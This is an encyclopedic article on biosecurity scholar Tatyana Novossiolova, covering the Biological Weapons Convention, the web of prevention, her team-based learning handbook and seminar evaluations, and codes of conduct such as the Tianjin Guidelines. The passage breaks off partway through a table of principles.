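# Tatyana Novossiolova on biosecurity education and the convergence of AI with the life sciences

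## Novossiolova's career and the web of prevention

Tatyana Novossiolova is a Bulgarian scholar of biosecurity, the field concerned with preventing people from using biology to cause harm. She works at the Center for the Study of Democracy, a policy institute in Sofia. She writes mainly about the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that has banned biological and toxin weapons since 1975, and she trains life scientists to notice how others could misuse their work. In most of this work, she asks what a society needs beyond a ban to keep the life sciences peaceful. Her answers include teaching, professional codes and, in a much smaller group of texts, the governance of AI and other technologies that are merging with biology. She wrote many of these texts with co-authors, who share the views in them.

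Novossiolova came to biosecurity as an undergraduate at the University of Bradford in England. In the acknowledgements to her doctoral thesis, *Dual-Use Science and Bioethics* (2015), she thanks Simon Whitby for drawing her attention to the misuse of legitimate research in a second-year arms control class. Whitby and his Bradford colleague Malcolm Dando then took her on to work on biosecurity education, first as an intern and later as a doctoral candidate. The International Federation of Biosafety Associations (IFBA) lists her degrees as a BA in International Relations and Security Studies and a PhD in International Politics and Security, both from Bradford. With Whitby, Dando and Gerald Walther, she edited *Preventing Biological Threats* (2015), a 446-page guide to biological security. Her collaboration with Whitby and Dando continued after her studies. All three are listed as members of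 London Metropolitan University's Biological Security Research Centre, and as a member she co-wrote a five-part comics series about the responsibilities of life scientists.

Novossiolova held a research fellowship in the Law Program of her Sofia institute in 2021 and later became a senior analyst there. She has also worked with IFBA in various roles for more than eight years and sits on its committee for equity and inclusion. In 2021 she was a consultant in Ukraine for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and helped develop an advanced course in biosafety and biosecurity for laboratory professionals. The OSCE's *Strengthening Biological Safety and Security in Ukraine*, a package of projects that ran from 2020 to 2024, combined training for life scientists with new legislation and a system of veterinary surveillance.

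Her thesis became a book, *Governance of Biotechnology in Post-Soviet Russia*, which Palgrave Macmillan published in July 2017. Novossiolova examines how Russia governs a growing biotechnology sector with institutions and habits inherited from the Soviet Union, which had run an intense biological weapons programme. Her main concept is structural inertia, which she borrowed from management studies. She uses it to describe how Soviet-style power relations and ways of thinking persisted after 1990, although the state and its formal rules had changed.

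The thesis draws on policy documents, histories of Soviet science and many hours of conversation with scientists and officials from the region. Novossiolova describes a government with many programmes to expand biotechnology but very few to deal with its ethical and security risks. Russia had a national bioethics committee as early as 1992, yet she found only three universities, in Moscow, Novosibirsk and Krasnoyarsk, where bioethics courses introduced students to biosecurity. She judged that formal regulation had reached its limits because the legal framework existed without a professional culture to match. That finding partly explains her later interest in teaching, although she left it to further research to test whether talking to scientists about misuse would change how they work.

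### The treaty and its limits

The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972. States that join may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological and toxin weapons or their means of delivery. They must also prevent anyone else from doing so on territory under their control, as *Complementarity of International Instruments in the Field of Biosecurity* sets out. The treaty allows peaceful microbiology, including the exchange of microbes and equipment between countries. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits using such weapons in war.

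The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans agents and toxins, whatever their origin, "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The drafters chose this rule, called the general purpose criterion, instead of a list of forbidden germs. A laboratory developing a vaccine may keep a dangerous pathogen in the amounts the work requires, but it would break the rule if it built up a stock far beyond that need. Because the criterion does not depend on any technique, it also applies to agents made by methods not yet invented. However, someone has to judge purpose from the size of a stock and the explanations offered, and the BWC has no inspectorate to do this.

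The general purpose criterion is difficult to apply to dual-use research, which Husbands (2014), in *Responsibilities or Requirements*, describes as research that scientists undertake for beneficial ends but that could be misused to cause deliberate harm. Such work meets the criterion because its purpose is peaceful, but somebody else may later misuse the results. A narrower term, dual-use research of concern, covers work whose products or knowledge someone could directly misapply to create a significant threat to health, agriculture or the environment. The narrower category is more practical for a committee screening real projects, because a great deal of biology could conceivably be misused.

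### Two regimes, one web

The "web of prevention" is the set of treaties, laws, controls and professional practices that together keep the life sciences to peaceful uses. Novossiolova, Whitby, Dando and Graham Pearson drew up a model of it in *The vital importance of a web of prevention* (2021). The paper revisits a 1997 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* by Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down. He argued that national security and environmental protection were both pushing states towards stronger biological controls, and that the two pressures reinforced each other.

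Sources differ on the origin of the phrase "web of prevention". Novossiolova and colleagues date the concept to the early 1990s and cite a 1993 article by Pearson, though its title uses "the web of deterrence". Husbands credits the International Committee of the Red Cross with introducing the "web of prevention" in 2002. Both may be right if Pearson supplied the idea and the Red Cross brought the current wording into use.

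The 2021 model sorts international instruments by their main purpose. Biosafety means preventing accidental releases of pathogens and toxins, and it also covers naturally occurring disease. Biosecurity means preventing deliberate release and misuse.

Prohibition is the first of four parts on the biosecurity side. The BWC and the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) both cover toxins, and the Geneva Protocol adds the ban on use. Any state that suspects it has been attacked can ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, even if it does not belong to the BWC. A BWC member can also take a suspected breach to the UN Security Council, and members must assist any member that a breach has endangered. Novossiolova and colleagues see a gap in these arrangements because no designated international mechanism exists to coordinate the response to a deliberate outbreak.

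Export controls are meant to keep materials and equipment from reaching a weapons programme through ordinary trade. The BWC forbids its members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and states carry out that duty through licensing rules. Members of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement dating from 1985 that had 43 members in 2021, require licences for the same kinds of equipment, pathogens and toxins.

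The BWC's text does not mention non-state groups, a gap that counter-terrorism measures fill. Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires all states, including those outside the BWC, to enforce domestic controls on biological materials and refuse any support to non-state actors who seek biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

The remaining part of the web combines the physical security of laboratories with the management of dual-use research, and it is the part that involves working scientists. At their Eighth Review Conference in 2016, BWC members endorsed awareness-raising, training and voluntary codes of conduct for people in the life sciences. The World Organisation for Animal Health has published guidelines that share responsibility for identifying dual-use risks among researchers, their institutions, funders, companies, educators, publishers and regulators. Novossiolova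 and colleagues concede that the definition of dual-use research of concern is broad, but they find it a useful way to start discussing the subject with scientists.

The biosafety side has three parts. The first covers food safety and "one health", the idea that the health of people, animals and ecosystems is connected. Its main legal instrument is the 2005 International Health Regulations, which require states to detect, assess and report disease events. The second protects biodiversity. The Cartagena Protocol of 2003 deals with the risks of living modified organisms, and an expert group under the Convention on Biological Diversity studies synthetic biology, including gene drives, which are engineered traits that spread through a wild population. The third is the safe handling and transport of pathogens. Laboratories have a management standard for this, ISO 35001, and the World Health Organization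 (WHO) publishes the *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*.

Biosafety and biosecurity measures overlap, which supports the paper's argument. A laboratory that follows ISO 35001 to prevent accidents also makes theft harder. The 2020 edition of the WHO manual recommends that institutional biosafety committees also look for dual-use risks when scientists propose a project, while they carry it out, and before they present or publish the results. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety's rules against illegal shipments of modified organisms appear in the paper under export controls, on the biosecurity side.

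### The argument, and a disputed outbreak

The case for running the two regimes together has two premises. The first is that investigators may never find out where an outbreak came from. Public health services have traditionally dealt with natural disease, laboratory safety officers with accidents, and disarmament and security officials with deliberate attacks, but the first cases may not show which of these is the cause. The second is that the same surveillance, diagnosis, reporting and treatment capacities are needed for all three. In 2004, WHO advised states to build their defences against deliberate releases into existing public health systems instead of setting up separate ones. On this reasoning, a country that keeps its biosafety and biosecurity people apart duplicates effort and may lose the first days of an outbreak to a dispute over who is responsible for handling it. Novossiolova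 and colleagues conclude that states should implement both regimes through integrated national policies.

Their own example is COVID-19. In March 2021 a joint WHO-China study rated transmission to people through an intermediate animal host as likely to very likely, and a laboratory incident as extremely unlikely. A group of prominent scientists responded in *Science* by calling for a transparent investigation under independent oversight. The US National Academies echoed the call and warned against misinformation and personal attacks on scientists. Novossiolova and her co-authors take no side, and the disagreement alone illustrates their first premise very well. The pandemic also supports the second premise, at least for the response, because hospitals needed the same tests and protective equipment whichever account was true.

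The example supports the conclusion less than it seems to. The 2021 model places both natural disease and laboratory accidents under biosafety. The two explanations that the WHO-China study weighed therefore fall under the same regime, and the dispute between them shows little about the need to join biosafety to the other regime. The 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk is a better test. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat for more than a decade, but the spores had escaped from a military facility. The escape was an accident, and so a biosafety matter, but it happened inside a weapons programme that the BWC prohibited, and the doctors who saw the first patients could not tell which set of rules had failed.

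The second premise also supports joint surveillance and response more firmly than joint prevention, which is a problem when the aim is a web of prevention. Shared capacities matter most once an outbreak has begun. Before then, the tools have less in common. Export licensing restricts what terrorists can buy, while laboratory filters guard against accidental releases, and neither helps with the other problem.

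Another possible objection to the web of prevention is that it is so wide that nobody in particular is accountable for it. Under the animal health guidelines, researchers, funders, publishers and regulators all share a duty "to differing degrees", so a university could wait for the funder to act, and the funder could wait for the journal. Novossiolova and colleagues have a partial reply, since international law makes states responsible for implementation and the WHO manual assigns the screening of research to a specific committee. However, the model has no rule for resolving conflicts. If public health officials wanted to share data about a pathogen at once and security officials wanted to withhold some of it, a country that adopted the model would have to decide for itself who prevails.

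Then there is legal force, which varies enormously from strand to strand. Sorted by how firmly they bind, the main instruments look like this:

| Legal force | Instruments in the web |
|---|---|
| Binding on all UN member states | Security Council Resolutions 1373 and 1540 |
| Binding on the states that belong to them | BWC, CWC, Geneva Protocol, Cartagena Protocol, International Health Regulations |
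| Informal arrangement among participating states | Australia Group |
| Voluntary standards and guidance | ISO 35001, the WHO manual, the animal health guidelines on dual use |

A diagram that shows all of these as strands of one web can make a government that issues guidance but stays out of the treaties look better than it should. Still, the mixture is defensible. Husbands distinguishes requirements, which scientists must meet by law, from responsibilities, which they should meet because their profession expects it. She regards the two as complementary and thinks responsible conduct is a good foundation for discussing the law. Novossiolova's study of Russia supports this view, since she found that the laws were in place there but the professional ethos was missing. However, neither can replace the other. A laboratory can face prosecution for breaking a national law under Resolution 1540,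 but may lose only some reputation for ignoring a voluntary code.

The 2021 paper makes four recommendations, sensibly starting with the binding agreements. Some states had still not ratified the BWC, the CWC, the Geneva Protocol or the Cartagena Protocol, and the paper recommends that all of them join. It also recommends that negotiators on disarmament, health and modified organisms keep each other informed of what they agree. The third recommendation is to use semi-formal forums, such as the Global Health Security Agenda, where industry and academia can meet governments. The fourth is for each state to carry out every part of the web through an integrated national approach. These are directions more than plans, since the paper gives no costs, no order of priority and no measure by which a government could tell that its web had become stronger. The paper fairly describes the web as a "conceptual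 tool".

The meaning of "biosecurity" varies across Novossiolova's texts. In her manual for teachers, the *Biological Security Education Handbook* (2016), it means successfully minimising the risk that people will deliberately *or accidentally* misuse the biological sciences in a harmful way. A 2019 version of the web paper, by Novossiolova and her co-authors, kept that broad sense, but the 2021 version moved accidents to biosafety and limited biosecurity to deliberate acts. London Metropolitan University uses a still broader definition of biological security that includes preventing natural disease. Part of the gap that the 2021 paper tries to bridge comes from its own definitions, because careless laboratory work that harms people is already a biosecurity problem under the 2016 definition.

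### Beyond biology

Three months before the web paper appeared, Novossiolova made a similar argument about a wider range of dangers. *Effective and Comprehensive CBRN Security Risk Management in the 21st Century* (Novossiolova and Martellini, 2021) deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks together. She wrote it with Maurizio Martellini, an Italian physicist and disarmament expert, mainly with European Union policy in mind. They argue that governments alone cannot uphold the treaties against weapons of mass destruction. The professions that handle dangerous materials and knowledge must also make the norms part of their daily procedures and behaviour, and national, regional and international strategies must fit together. Like the web paper, this one calls for measures against accidents and deliberate misuse to form one system.

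Novossiolova and Martellini propose a national framework with five components. Three are fields of action: oversight of materials, information and research; law enforcement and counter-terrorism; and civil protection. They treat oversight as the critical field because the other two cannot function well without it. The remaining two components are ways of working. A "whole-of-government" approach coordinates ministries and agencies through binding laws and non-binding strategies and guidelines. A "whole-of-society" approach brings in companies, universities, professional associations and the public, who contribute their own rules, such as codes of conduct, operating procedures and training.

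The paper offers little evidence of an actual terrorist threat. It cites Europol, the EU police agency, which recorded three incidents with CBRN materials in EU countries in 2018 and no such terrorist incidents in 2019, although extremists continued to discuss attacks of this kind online. These numbers are too small to establish a trend. The paper is more persuasive when it cites the nerve agent attacks on Kim Jong Nam in 2017, Sergei and Yulia Skripal in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2020, and Europol's observation that relevant knowledge has become easier to acquire.

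Grouping the four dangers also hides a difference in the international bodies that deal with them. The International Atomic Energy Agency works on nuclear safety and security, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons implements the CWC, but the BWC has no organisation of comparable size or powers. More of the work that Novossiolova and Martellini describe therefore falls, in biology, to national authorities and to the laboratories, universities and professional bodies where scientists train.

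## Teaching biosecurity through team-based learning

Many parts of the web of prevention depend on scientists noticing that their own work could help someone cause harm. Novossiolova argues that most scientists have never learned to do this and that a lecture will not teach them.

Novossiolova drew up guidelines for biosecurity courses after hundreds of hours with lecturers, students and laboratory staff. She assumes that most learners know little about the subject and will have heard of it only from the media, a conference or a colleague. *Biosecurity Education and the International Biological Security Education Network (IBSEN)* (Shang, 2025) quotes the WHO's global framework on biological risks, which similarly describes "a widespread lack of awareness" that work in the life sciences could endanger the public.

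Biosecurity education matters because people have to apply the rules. A biosafety committee can review only the risks it knows about, and a researcher who has never heard of dual-use research has little reason to report any. In the conclusion to the guide that Whitby and colleagues edited, Novossiolova and Whitby cite a 2015 statement in which three British research funders said that scientists should manage the risks of misuse mainly through self-governance. Self-governance works only if scientists can recognise a problem.

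*Effective and Sustainable Biosecurity Education* (Novossiolova, Mancini and Dando, 2013), presented at a side event during BWC talks in Geneva, recommends active learning, in which learners solve problems, argue and assess their own progress while the instructor mostly guides. The recommendation is based on an observation by the US National Academy of Sciences that people are bad at connecting separate fields of knowledge unless their education specifically helps them. For example, a biologist might hear a good lecture on the BWC and still not think of it when planning an experiment. The presentation also drew a lesson from nuclear security, where education had needed long-term planning, money and leadership from states.

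The argument deals with ignorance, but some of the worst misuse of biology had other causes. The scientists who built the Soviet weapons programme knew what they were making. In one exercise from Novossiolova's own teaching material, the possible answers to what drove the weapons programmes of the twentieth century include patriotic duty and the pursuit of research funding. Training might help colleagues notice such work and object to it, but it is much less likely to stop someone who already understands the danger and has decided to go ahead.

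### The Handbook and a two-hour session

Novossiolova wrote the *Biological Security Education Handbook* to accompany *Preventing Biological Threats*, a guide published a month earlier. The guide supplies the reading, with chapters on subjects such as the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the FBI's work with biologists and the national systems of Denmark, Jordan, South Africa and Canada. The Handbook has a set of exercises for each of 17 chapters. The governments of Canada and the United Kingdom funded both books.

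The format is team-based learning (TBL), which two colleagues at Bradford, Simon Tweddell and Rebecca McCarter, had introduced to her. Learners prepare alone, take a test alone and then in teams, and apply what they have read to shared problems. Novossiolova designed each set of exercises backwards. She first decided what learners should be able to do by the end, then how to test it, and only then chose the material. A typical session follows this sequence:

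| Step | Approximate time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Prior reading | In the week before | Learners read one chapter of the guide |
| Individual test | 10 minutes | Each learner answers a short closed-book quiz |
| Team test | 10 minutes | Teams discuss the same questions and answer them together |
| Appeal and feedback | 20 minutes | Learners dispute questions or answers, and the instructor explains the difficult points |
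| First application exercise | 15 minutes | Every team chooses an option for the same problem and defends it |
| Second application exercise | 45 minutes | Teams complete a practical task and present the result |
| Debrief | 10 minutes | Learners discuss what they found useful |

The individual test shows who has done the reading, and the team test makes learners explain their answers to each other. Someone who arrives unprepared lets down four to six teammates, and Novossiolova relies on that pressure more than on the instructor's authority. During the appeal, learners can object to the wording of a question or to the official answer if they give reasons, and the instructor has to take the objection seriously.

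The instructor forms teams of five to seven people, keeping friends from clustering and giving each team a mix of backgrounds. In her notes for facilitators, Novossiolova suggests lining learners up by seniority, experience or how strongly they agree with a statement, then having them count off. With 35 learners and seven teams, every seventh person in the line joins the same team, so each team includes both junior and senior people, or both sceptics and enthusiasts.

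In the first application exercise, all teams hold up a lettered card at the same time. If they answered in turn, later teams could copy a confident earlier one, and the disagreement the instructor wants to discuss would disappear. Novossiolova also wrote the options so that none stands out as the single correct answer. A team cannot find the answer in the reading and has to give reasons for its choice, which is closer to what a biosafety committee does. She somewhat weakens this by inviting instructors to decide which option to treat as correct, because a class that expects a verdict may spend its time guessing what the instructor thinks.

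One-off sessions are harder to run well because peer pressure builds up over a term, while the teams at a single seminar last only for that session. Novossiolova acknowledges this and advises instructors to send out the reading early, remind participants about it, and have a short film or introduction ready in case more than half of them have not done the reading. The problem is common because, as she notes, few life science departments have room for a full course on biosecurity.

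### The H5N1 exercise

The exercises in Chapter 2 of the Handbook concern a dispute over whether to publish research on H5N1, a bird flu virus. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of the virus that could spread between mammals. In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that journals publish the research only with key details removed. In January 2012 influenza researchers called for a temporary halt to such work. The board later reversed its position, and *Science* published the Dutch study.

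After the quiz, teams decide who bears the chief responsibility for the prolonged debate. They have eight candidates:

- the media, for spreading panic;
- the funding agencies, for not demanding an analysis of risks and benefits;
- the local biosafety committees, for not insisting on risk assessments before, during and after the experiments;
- the scientists, for not planning how to handle security concerns before they applied for money;
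- the NSABB, for not allowing publication in December 2011;
- the security community, for not having guidelines on what research to restrict;
- the editors of *Science* and *Nature*, for consulting the government and the board instead of simply publishing;
- the US government, for not classifying the manuscripts.

A team's choice of whom to blame shows what it thinks went wrong. A team that blames the editors probably believes the papers should have come out at once, whereas one that blames the government for not classifying them believes they should have been kept secret. A team that blames the funders, the committees or the scientists places the failure before there was anything to publish. A mixed team of, say, a virologist, a law student and a safety officer is unlikely to agree quickly, and its members have to explain their assumptions to reach a joint answer.

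However, the wording presupposes that a long debate was bad. A team that considered the debate healthy would have no card to hold up. Novossiolova used a broader version at a Bradford seminar in 2012. Its question was whether there had been a better way to handle the controversy, and one option was that the scientists should not have done the experiment at all. The 2016 list omits that option, so the later exercise leads teams towards faults in the process and away from the question of whether some research is too dangerous to do.

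In the second exercise, teams take a research project from first idea to publication. For each of six stages they name the scientists' responsibilities and at least one action to address a possible security concern. Novossiolova leaves the answers blank. A team might fill them in like this:

| Stage | A responsibility of the scientists | A possible action |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and design | Consider whether others could misuse the results | Look for a less risky way to answer the same question |
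| Funding application and award | Be open with the funder about foreseeable risks | Include an analysis of risks and benefits |
| Institutional approval | Give the biosafety committee a full account | Request a review of dual-use risks as well as safety |
| Ongoing research | Watch for results that change the risk | Pause and consult the committee if this happens |
| Writing the manuscript | Consider the security effects of the details | Ask an adviser outside the project to read the draft |
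| Publication | Communicate the work responsibly | Agree with the journal how to explain its purpose and safeguards |

This task corrects a weakness of the first one, which places blame on one party even though prevention can happen at every stage. A concern that a scientist raises at the design stage is much easier to address than one that an editor raises after the experiment.

The real case also complicates Novossiolova's argument for education. In the 2012 version, she described the Dutch scientists as "utterly unaware" of the concerns their work might raise, but a footnote in the guide explains that she made this up to provoke discussion. Fouchier had long taken part in Dutch debates about dual-use research and belonged to a focus group that worked on a national code of conduct for biosecurity. So the best-known dispute in her teaching material involved a lead scientist who already had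 the awareness the teaching is meant to create, and institutions still had no agreed way to handle his results. Instructors who omit the footnote give students a false picture of him.

### What the seminars measured

Between November 2012 and October 2015, Novossiolova and her partners tried the format, or parts of it, at ten seminars in Europe, Central Asia, the Middle East, North Africa and the United States. The attendance figures in the Handbook add up to about 514 people, including undergraduates, epidemiologists, biosafety officers and government officials. Novossiolova describes the feedback as "generally positive" and concludes that the format has proved effective at raising awareness. Several of the seminars were one-off events, including two that preceded conferences, so they mostly tested TBL under the conditions she considers less favourable.

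Chapter 20 of the guide has the most detailed results. It deals mainly with the Bradford seminar of November 2012, where 30 people worked in five teams for about three hours and then filled in a questionnaire. When asked "What did you gain from the session today?", 41% mentioned insights into team-based learning, 34% a better understanding of dual use and misuse, and 21% a better understanding of research ethics. More people mentioned the teaching method than either topic, but 41% of a group this small is about a dozen people, and the question was worded as if everyone had gained something. About a third said their understanding of teamwork had not changed.

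In 2012, participants in six European seminars answered the same multiple-choice question about which statement best defined the dual-use dilemma. Novossiolova's chapter compares 45 people from active-learning seminars at Bradford and Delft with 165 from lecture-based seminars at Milan, Turin, Coimbra and Granada, and the 30 from Bradford with 210 from seminars that did not use TBL. In her view, both comparisons show the advantage of active methods.

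They are weak evidence for it. Participants attended different universities in different countries and were not randomly assigned to a method. One of Bradford's five teams consisted of tutors and two biosecurity experts, who presumably already knew the definition. The same question also opened the Bradford quiz. If participants gave their answers after the quiz, they had already discussed it in their teams. If the answers came from the individual test, they mainly reflect the reading. The numbers are also odd. Delft accounts for 15 of the 45 active learners, so the group without TBL should have 180 people. The figure of 210 is the total for all six seminars, so Bradford's participants may have been counted in both groups.

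Giving a correct definition also takes much less than the judgement that Novossiolova wants to develop. Neither book includes a follow-up test some months later or records whether participants raised more concerns with their biosafety committees or changed an experiment.

The general evidence for active learning is stronger. In another chapter of the guide that Whitby and colleagues edited, Lida Anestidou and Jay Labov cite research showing that it improves students' performance in science, engineering and mathematics. They helped run week-long courses on responsible science for university teachers, the first of them in Jordan in 2012. Teachers there reported that the course covered too many topics, that many participants were new to active methods and that working in English was difficult. The organisers then cut the number of case studies from five to two. Anestidou and Labov wrote that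 further research was needed to find out whether active learning has the same effect in other educational settings. It is reasonable to expect some benefit for biosecurity teaching too, but the seminars do not show how large it is or how long it lasts.

Scale is a separate problem. In 2021 London Metropolitan University surveyed biosecurity education projects from the previous two decades, using 21 open and closed questions. Shang, who directs the university's Biological Security Research Centre, reports that scientists were still largely unaware of dual-use dangers and that the projects were uncoordinated. Yet one series that began in 2005 ran to 90 seminars in 13 countries, according to *Toward a collaborative, collective and integrative international CBRN security education*, by Magne, Ibbotson and colleagues. The projects may have reached too few people, or their lessons may not have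 lasted. Finding out which would require following the learners, which a survey of projects does not do.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) promotes seven approaches to biosecurity education: modules, specialised workshops, translations, certification programmes, dedicated centres, networks and online platforms. These are mostly ways of delivering and organising education, and TBL could be used in several of them. A government choosing between them would still need to know which ones change how scientists behave.

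### Cartoons and a proposed network

Biosecurity educators have since tried many lighter formats. An article from the Indian defence institute IDSA (2024) mentions podcasts, museum exhibits, graphic novels, mobile apps and paper escape games. Novossiolova created a cartoon series with Whitby, Dando, Lijun Shang and others at London Metropolitan. It explains dual use and the roles of the BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and is available in fourteen languages. Magne and colleagues, who work at the same centre, report very good feedback but give no measure of what readers learned.

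Cartoons are easier to use than TBL because they need no facilitator, no two-hour slot and little prior knowledge. But reading a cartoon is fairly passive, so by Novossiolova's own reasoning, cartoons would work best as preparation for a discussion.

The International Biological Security Education Network (IBSEN) tries to solve the coordination problem. London Metropolitan's Biological Security Research Centre founded it in February 2024 with a grant from the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. By July 2025 it had issued five newsletters and built a database of more than 400 contacts. Its textbook, *Essentials of Biological Security*, came out in 2024, and the team has considered turning the chapters into team-based learning exercises.

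IBSEN is mainly the work of Novossiolova's colleagues. Shang and Dando lead it with two research assistants, and she was not on the core team or the eight-member oversight board that Shang presented in August 2025. Her contribution is the earlier material the network draws on. Magne and colleagues cite her Handbook as a model of good practice and the cartoons as an example of teaching in several languages.

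Shang describes IBSEN as a pilot that the BWC might take up, and in 2025 this looked possible. A working group of BWC members had been negotiating ways to strengthen the treaty, and on 28 July its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, circulated a text recommending an "International Biosecurity Education Network". The BWC's small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, would set it up with outside partners. The network would help universities align and evaluate their courses, produce free teaching materials and arrange exchanges of students and staff. Shang argued for it at a side event on 12 August and in a statement to the session (Shang, 2025, *From concept to action*).

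The recommendation was only a proposal. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the talks for CBW Events, noted that Meyer called his text a tool and not an outcome in itself. Meyer then submitted the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) for the December session, but members had not adopted a final report by August 2026. Guthrie reported in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that members had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the text. The group works by consensus, and no part of the report commits anyone until members accept all of it.

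Guthrie reports that members at that session disagreed about whether donors outside the treaty's membership, such as the European Union, could contribute to a trust fund for international cooperation. Meyer had placed the education network under that heading in 2025, but Guthrie's accounts of the session do not mention the network. The outcome of the dispute could still affect any education network, because the Implementation Support Unit already lacks the money to meet members' requests for biosecurity education. The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a Review Conference in 2027. If members fail to agree, IBSEN can continue as a university project, but it will have to keep finding grants.

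## Codes of conduct and the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines

A code of conduct is a written set of standards that members of a profession or an institution usually accept voluntarily. For example, a laboratory that keeps a dangerous bacterium may need a licence by law, and the state can prosecute it for working without one. A safety standard such as ISO 35001 requires procedures for storing the samples and controlling who handles them. A code of conduct covers how the laboratory's scientists should behave, for example by consulting a committee before starting a project whose results others could misuse. An ethical statement is more general and might contain only the principle that scientists should do no harm.

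Novossiolova follows the sociologist Brian Rappert, who distinguished three kinds of code in 2004. Aspirational codes, or codes of ethics, set ideals, as the Hippocratic Oath does for doctors. Advisory codes, or codes of conduct in the narrow sense, give guidance and prompt debate. Enforceable codes, or codes of practice, require or forbid particular acts and belong to a wider system of professional or legal rules.

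These categories are hard to apply, even for the people who use them. Novossiolova and Martellini (2019), in *Promoting responsible science and CBRN security through codes of conduct and education*, treated the 2005 statement on biosecurity by the world's science academies and the Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists as advisory. Dando, Novossiolova and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an Aspirational (Ethical) Code under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, called both aspirational. The label matters in practice because researchers need a more detailed code alongside an aspirational text to know what to do day to day.

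Codes have worked best in professions that can punish their members. Novossiolova and Martellini describe how medicine, law and accountancy used them in the nineteenth century to earn public trust and the right to govern themselves. Members who broke the code could be expelled. Most research biologists need no licence, so a learned society cannot stop them from working by expelling them.

### From written principles to professional norms

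In 2005 the Australian government warned other BWC members that codes alone would achieve little. Many Australian scientists in dual-use fields had never considered that their work could help a weapons programme, and without education their attitudes would remain "largely unchanged". A few years later the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences issued a national biosecurity code covering awareness, publication, oversight, communication, access and transport. Dando and colleagues report that few institutions elsewhere adopted codes based on it. They think the main reason was the enormous effort of involving scientists in writing a code and putting it into practice.

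Novossiolova, Dando and Martellini (2021) argue in *Enhancing the Utility of Codes of Conduct for Chemical and Biological Security* (*ACS Chemical Health & Safety*) that codes and education reinforce each other. According to Shang (2024), in *Close the biological security education gap*, the article's central claim is that a code is effective to the extent that scientists internalise its principles as "tacit standards for appreciation and judgment", so that the principles become professional norms.

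An experienced biologist notices that an experiment lacks a control without consulting a rulebook, because practice has made such gaps obvious to her. On Novossiolova's account, the possibility of misuse has to become just as obvious, and for most scientists it is not. Shang also quotes a 2019 article in which Novossiolova and her co-authors argued that the idea of a biotechnologist deliberately helping to make weapons is "alien" to most people in the field, so they may not recognise dual use as a problem. A code's instruction to consider foreseeable harm is then of little use to scientists who do not foresee any harm.

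Active learning is meant to close this gap by giving scientists practice in making the judgement. Learners debate the code's principles and so work out what these would require in their own laboratory. The 2021 article uses examples of active learning to make this link, and Novossiolova's teaching material shows how a class might work. In *Code of Conduct*, a London Metropolitan University cartoon that she wrote with Dando and Shang, academics discuss a proposed code with their dean. They object that the curriculum has no space and ask whether preventing biological weapons is their job. One asks for lecturers to be trained first, and the meeting ends with a plan for staff and students to write the code together.

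In *Strengthening the Web of Prevention against Chemical and Biological Weapons*, her notes for teachers who use the cartoons, Novossiolova (2022) suggests combining the scene with a jigsaw exercise. Hay (2019) designed the exercise, *Hague Ethical Guidelines Jigsaw Exercise*, because discussions of ethical principles can seem dry. In a jigsaw, each group usually studies one principle, and the groups then re-form so that every new group has one person who can explain each principle. Hay's exercise is for 36 people, which means six groups of six and six principles. Covering a code of ten principles in one round would take a hundred people, so most instructors would have to choose which principles to include.

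The claim that a code works when its principles become norms is partly true by definition, if "works" means changing what scientists habitually do and a norm is a principle on which they habitually act. The claim that active learning produces this change is empirical, and the support for it is thin. Novossiolova and Martellini write only that there are "strong reasons to assume" that scientists who know the risks will be more competent at preventing misuse. Habits can also form in other ways. A funder could require a dual-use review with every grant application, and after some years researchers might consider it normal without having attended a seminar.

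### How the Tianjin Guidelines came about

Chemists wrote an international text of this kind first. In December 2014 Germany proposed a sort of Hippocratic Oath to the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention and then paid for two workshops, where scientists from 24 countries agreed on the Hague Ethical Guidelines. Their eight elements are sustainability, education, awareness and engagement, ethics, safety and security, accountability, oversight, and exchange of information. In 2015 the convention's members called the guidelines an important step. The next year, 30 scientists from 18 countries drew on them to draft a more practical Global Chemists' Code of Ethics.

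The biological counterpart began with a paper that China submitted to a BWC meeting in 2015. China and Pakistan proposed a model code for biological scientists at the Eighth Review Conference in 2016, using a draft by experts at Tianjin University. In June 2018 the university, China's foreign ministry and the BWC's Implementation Support Unit held a workshop in Tianjin, and the two countries submitted a revised version that August. Wang, Song and Zhang (2021) recall in *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* that a former chair of the BWC meetings suggested naming the proposal after the city.

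The text changed most in 2021. From January, Tianjin University worked on it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a US research centre, and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of more than 140 science academies. They held online workshops on 8 April and 26 May with more than 20 scientists from four continents. The US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry supported the work, although the two governments rarely cooperate on biological security. The IAP endorsed the result on 7 July, and China and Pakistan submitted it to the BWC's experts on 23 August.

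The 2021 version was less restrictive than the 2018 draft, under which scientists were to "limit or prohibit" the spread of findings that non-state actors might abuse. Under the new text, scientists and journals should balance the benefits of publication against its harms. A journal editor could have cited the 2018 wording as a reason to withhold the H5N1 papers, but either side of that dispute could cite the 2021 wording.

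### The ten principles

China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021) contains the full text. It defines "scientists" broadly enough to include funders, teachers and project managers. The ten principles fall roughly into four groups:

| Group | Principles | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Values and law | 1. Ethical standards; 2. Laws and norms; 4. Respect for research participants | Use biology for peaceful ends, know and obey the relevant law, and protect human and non-human participants |
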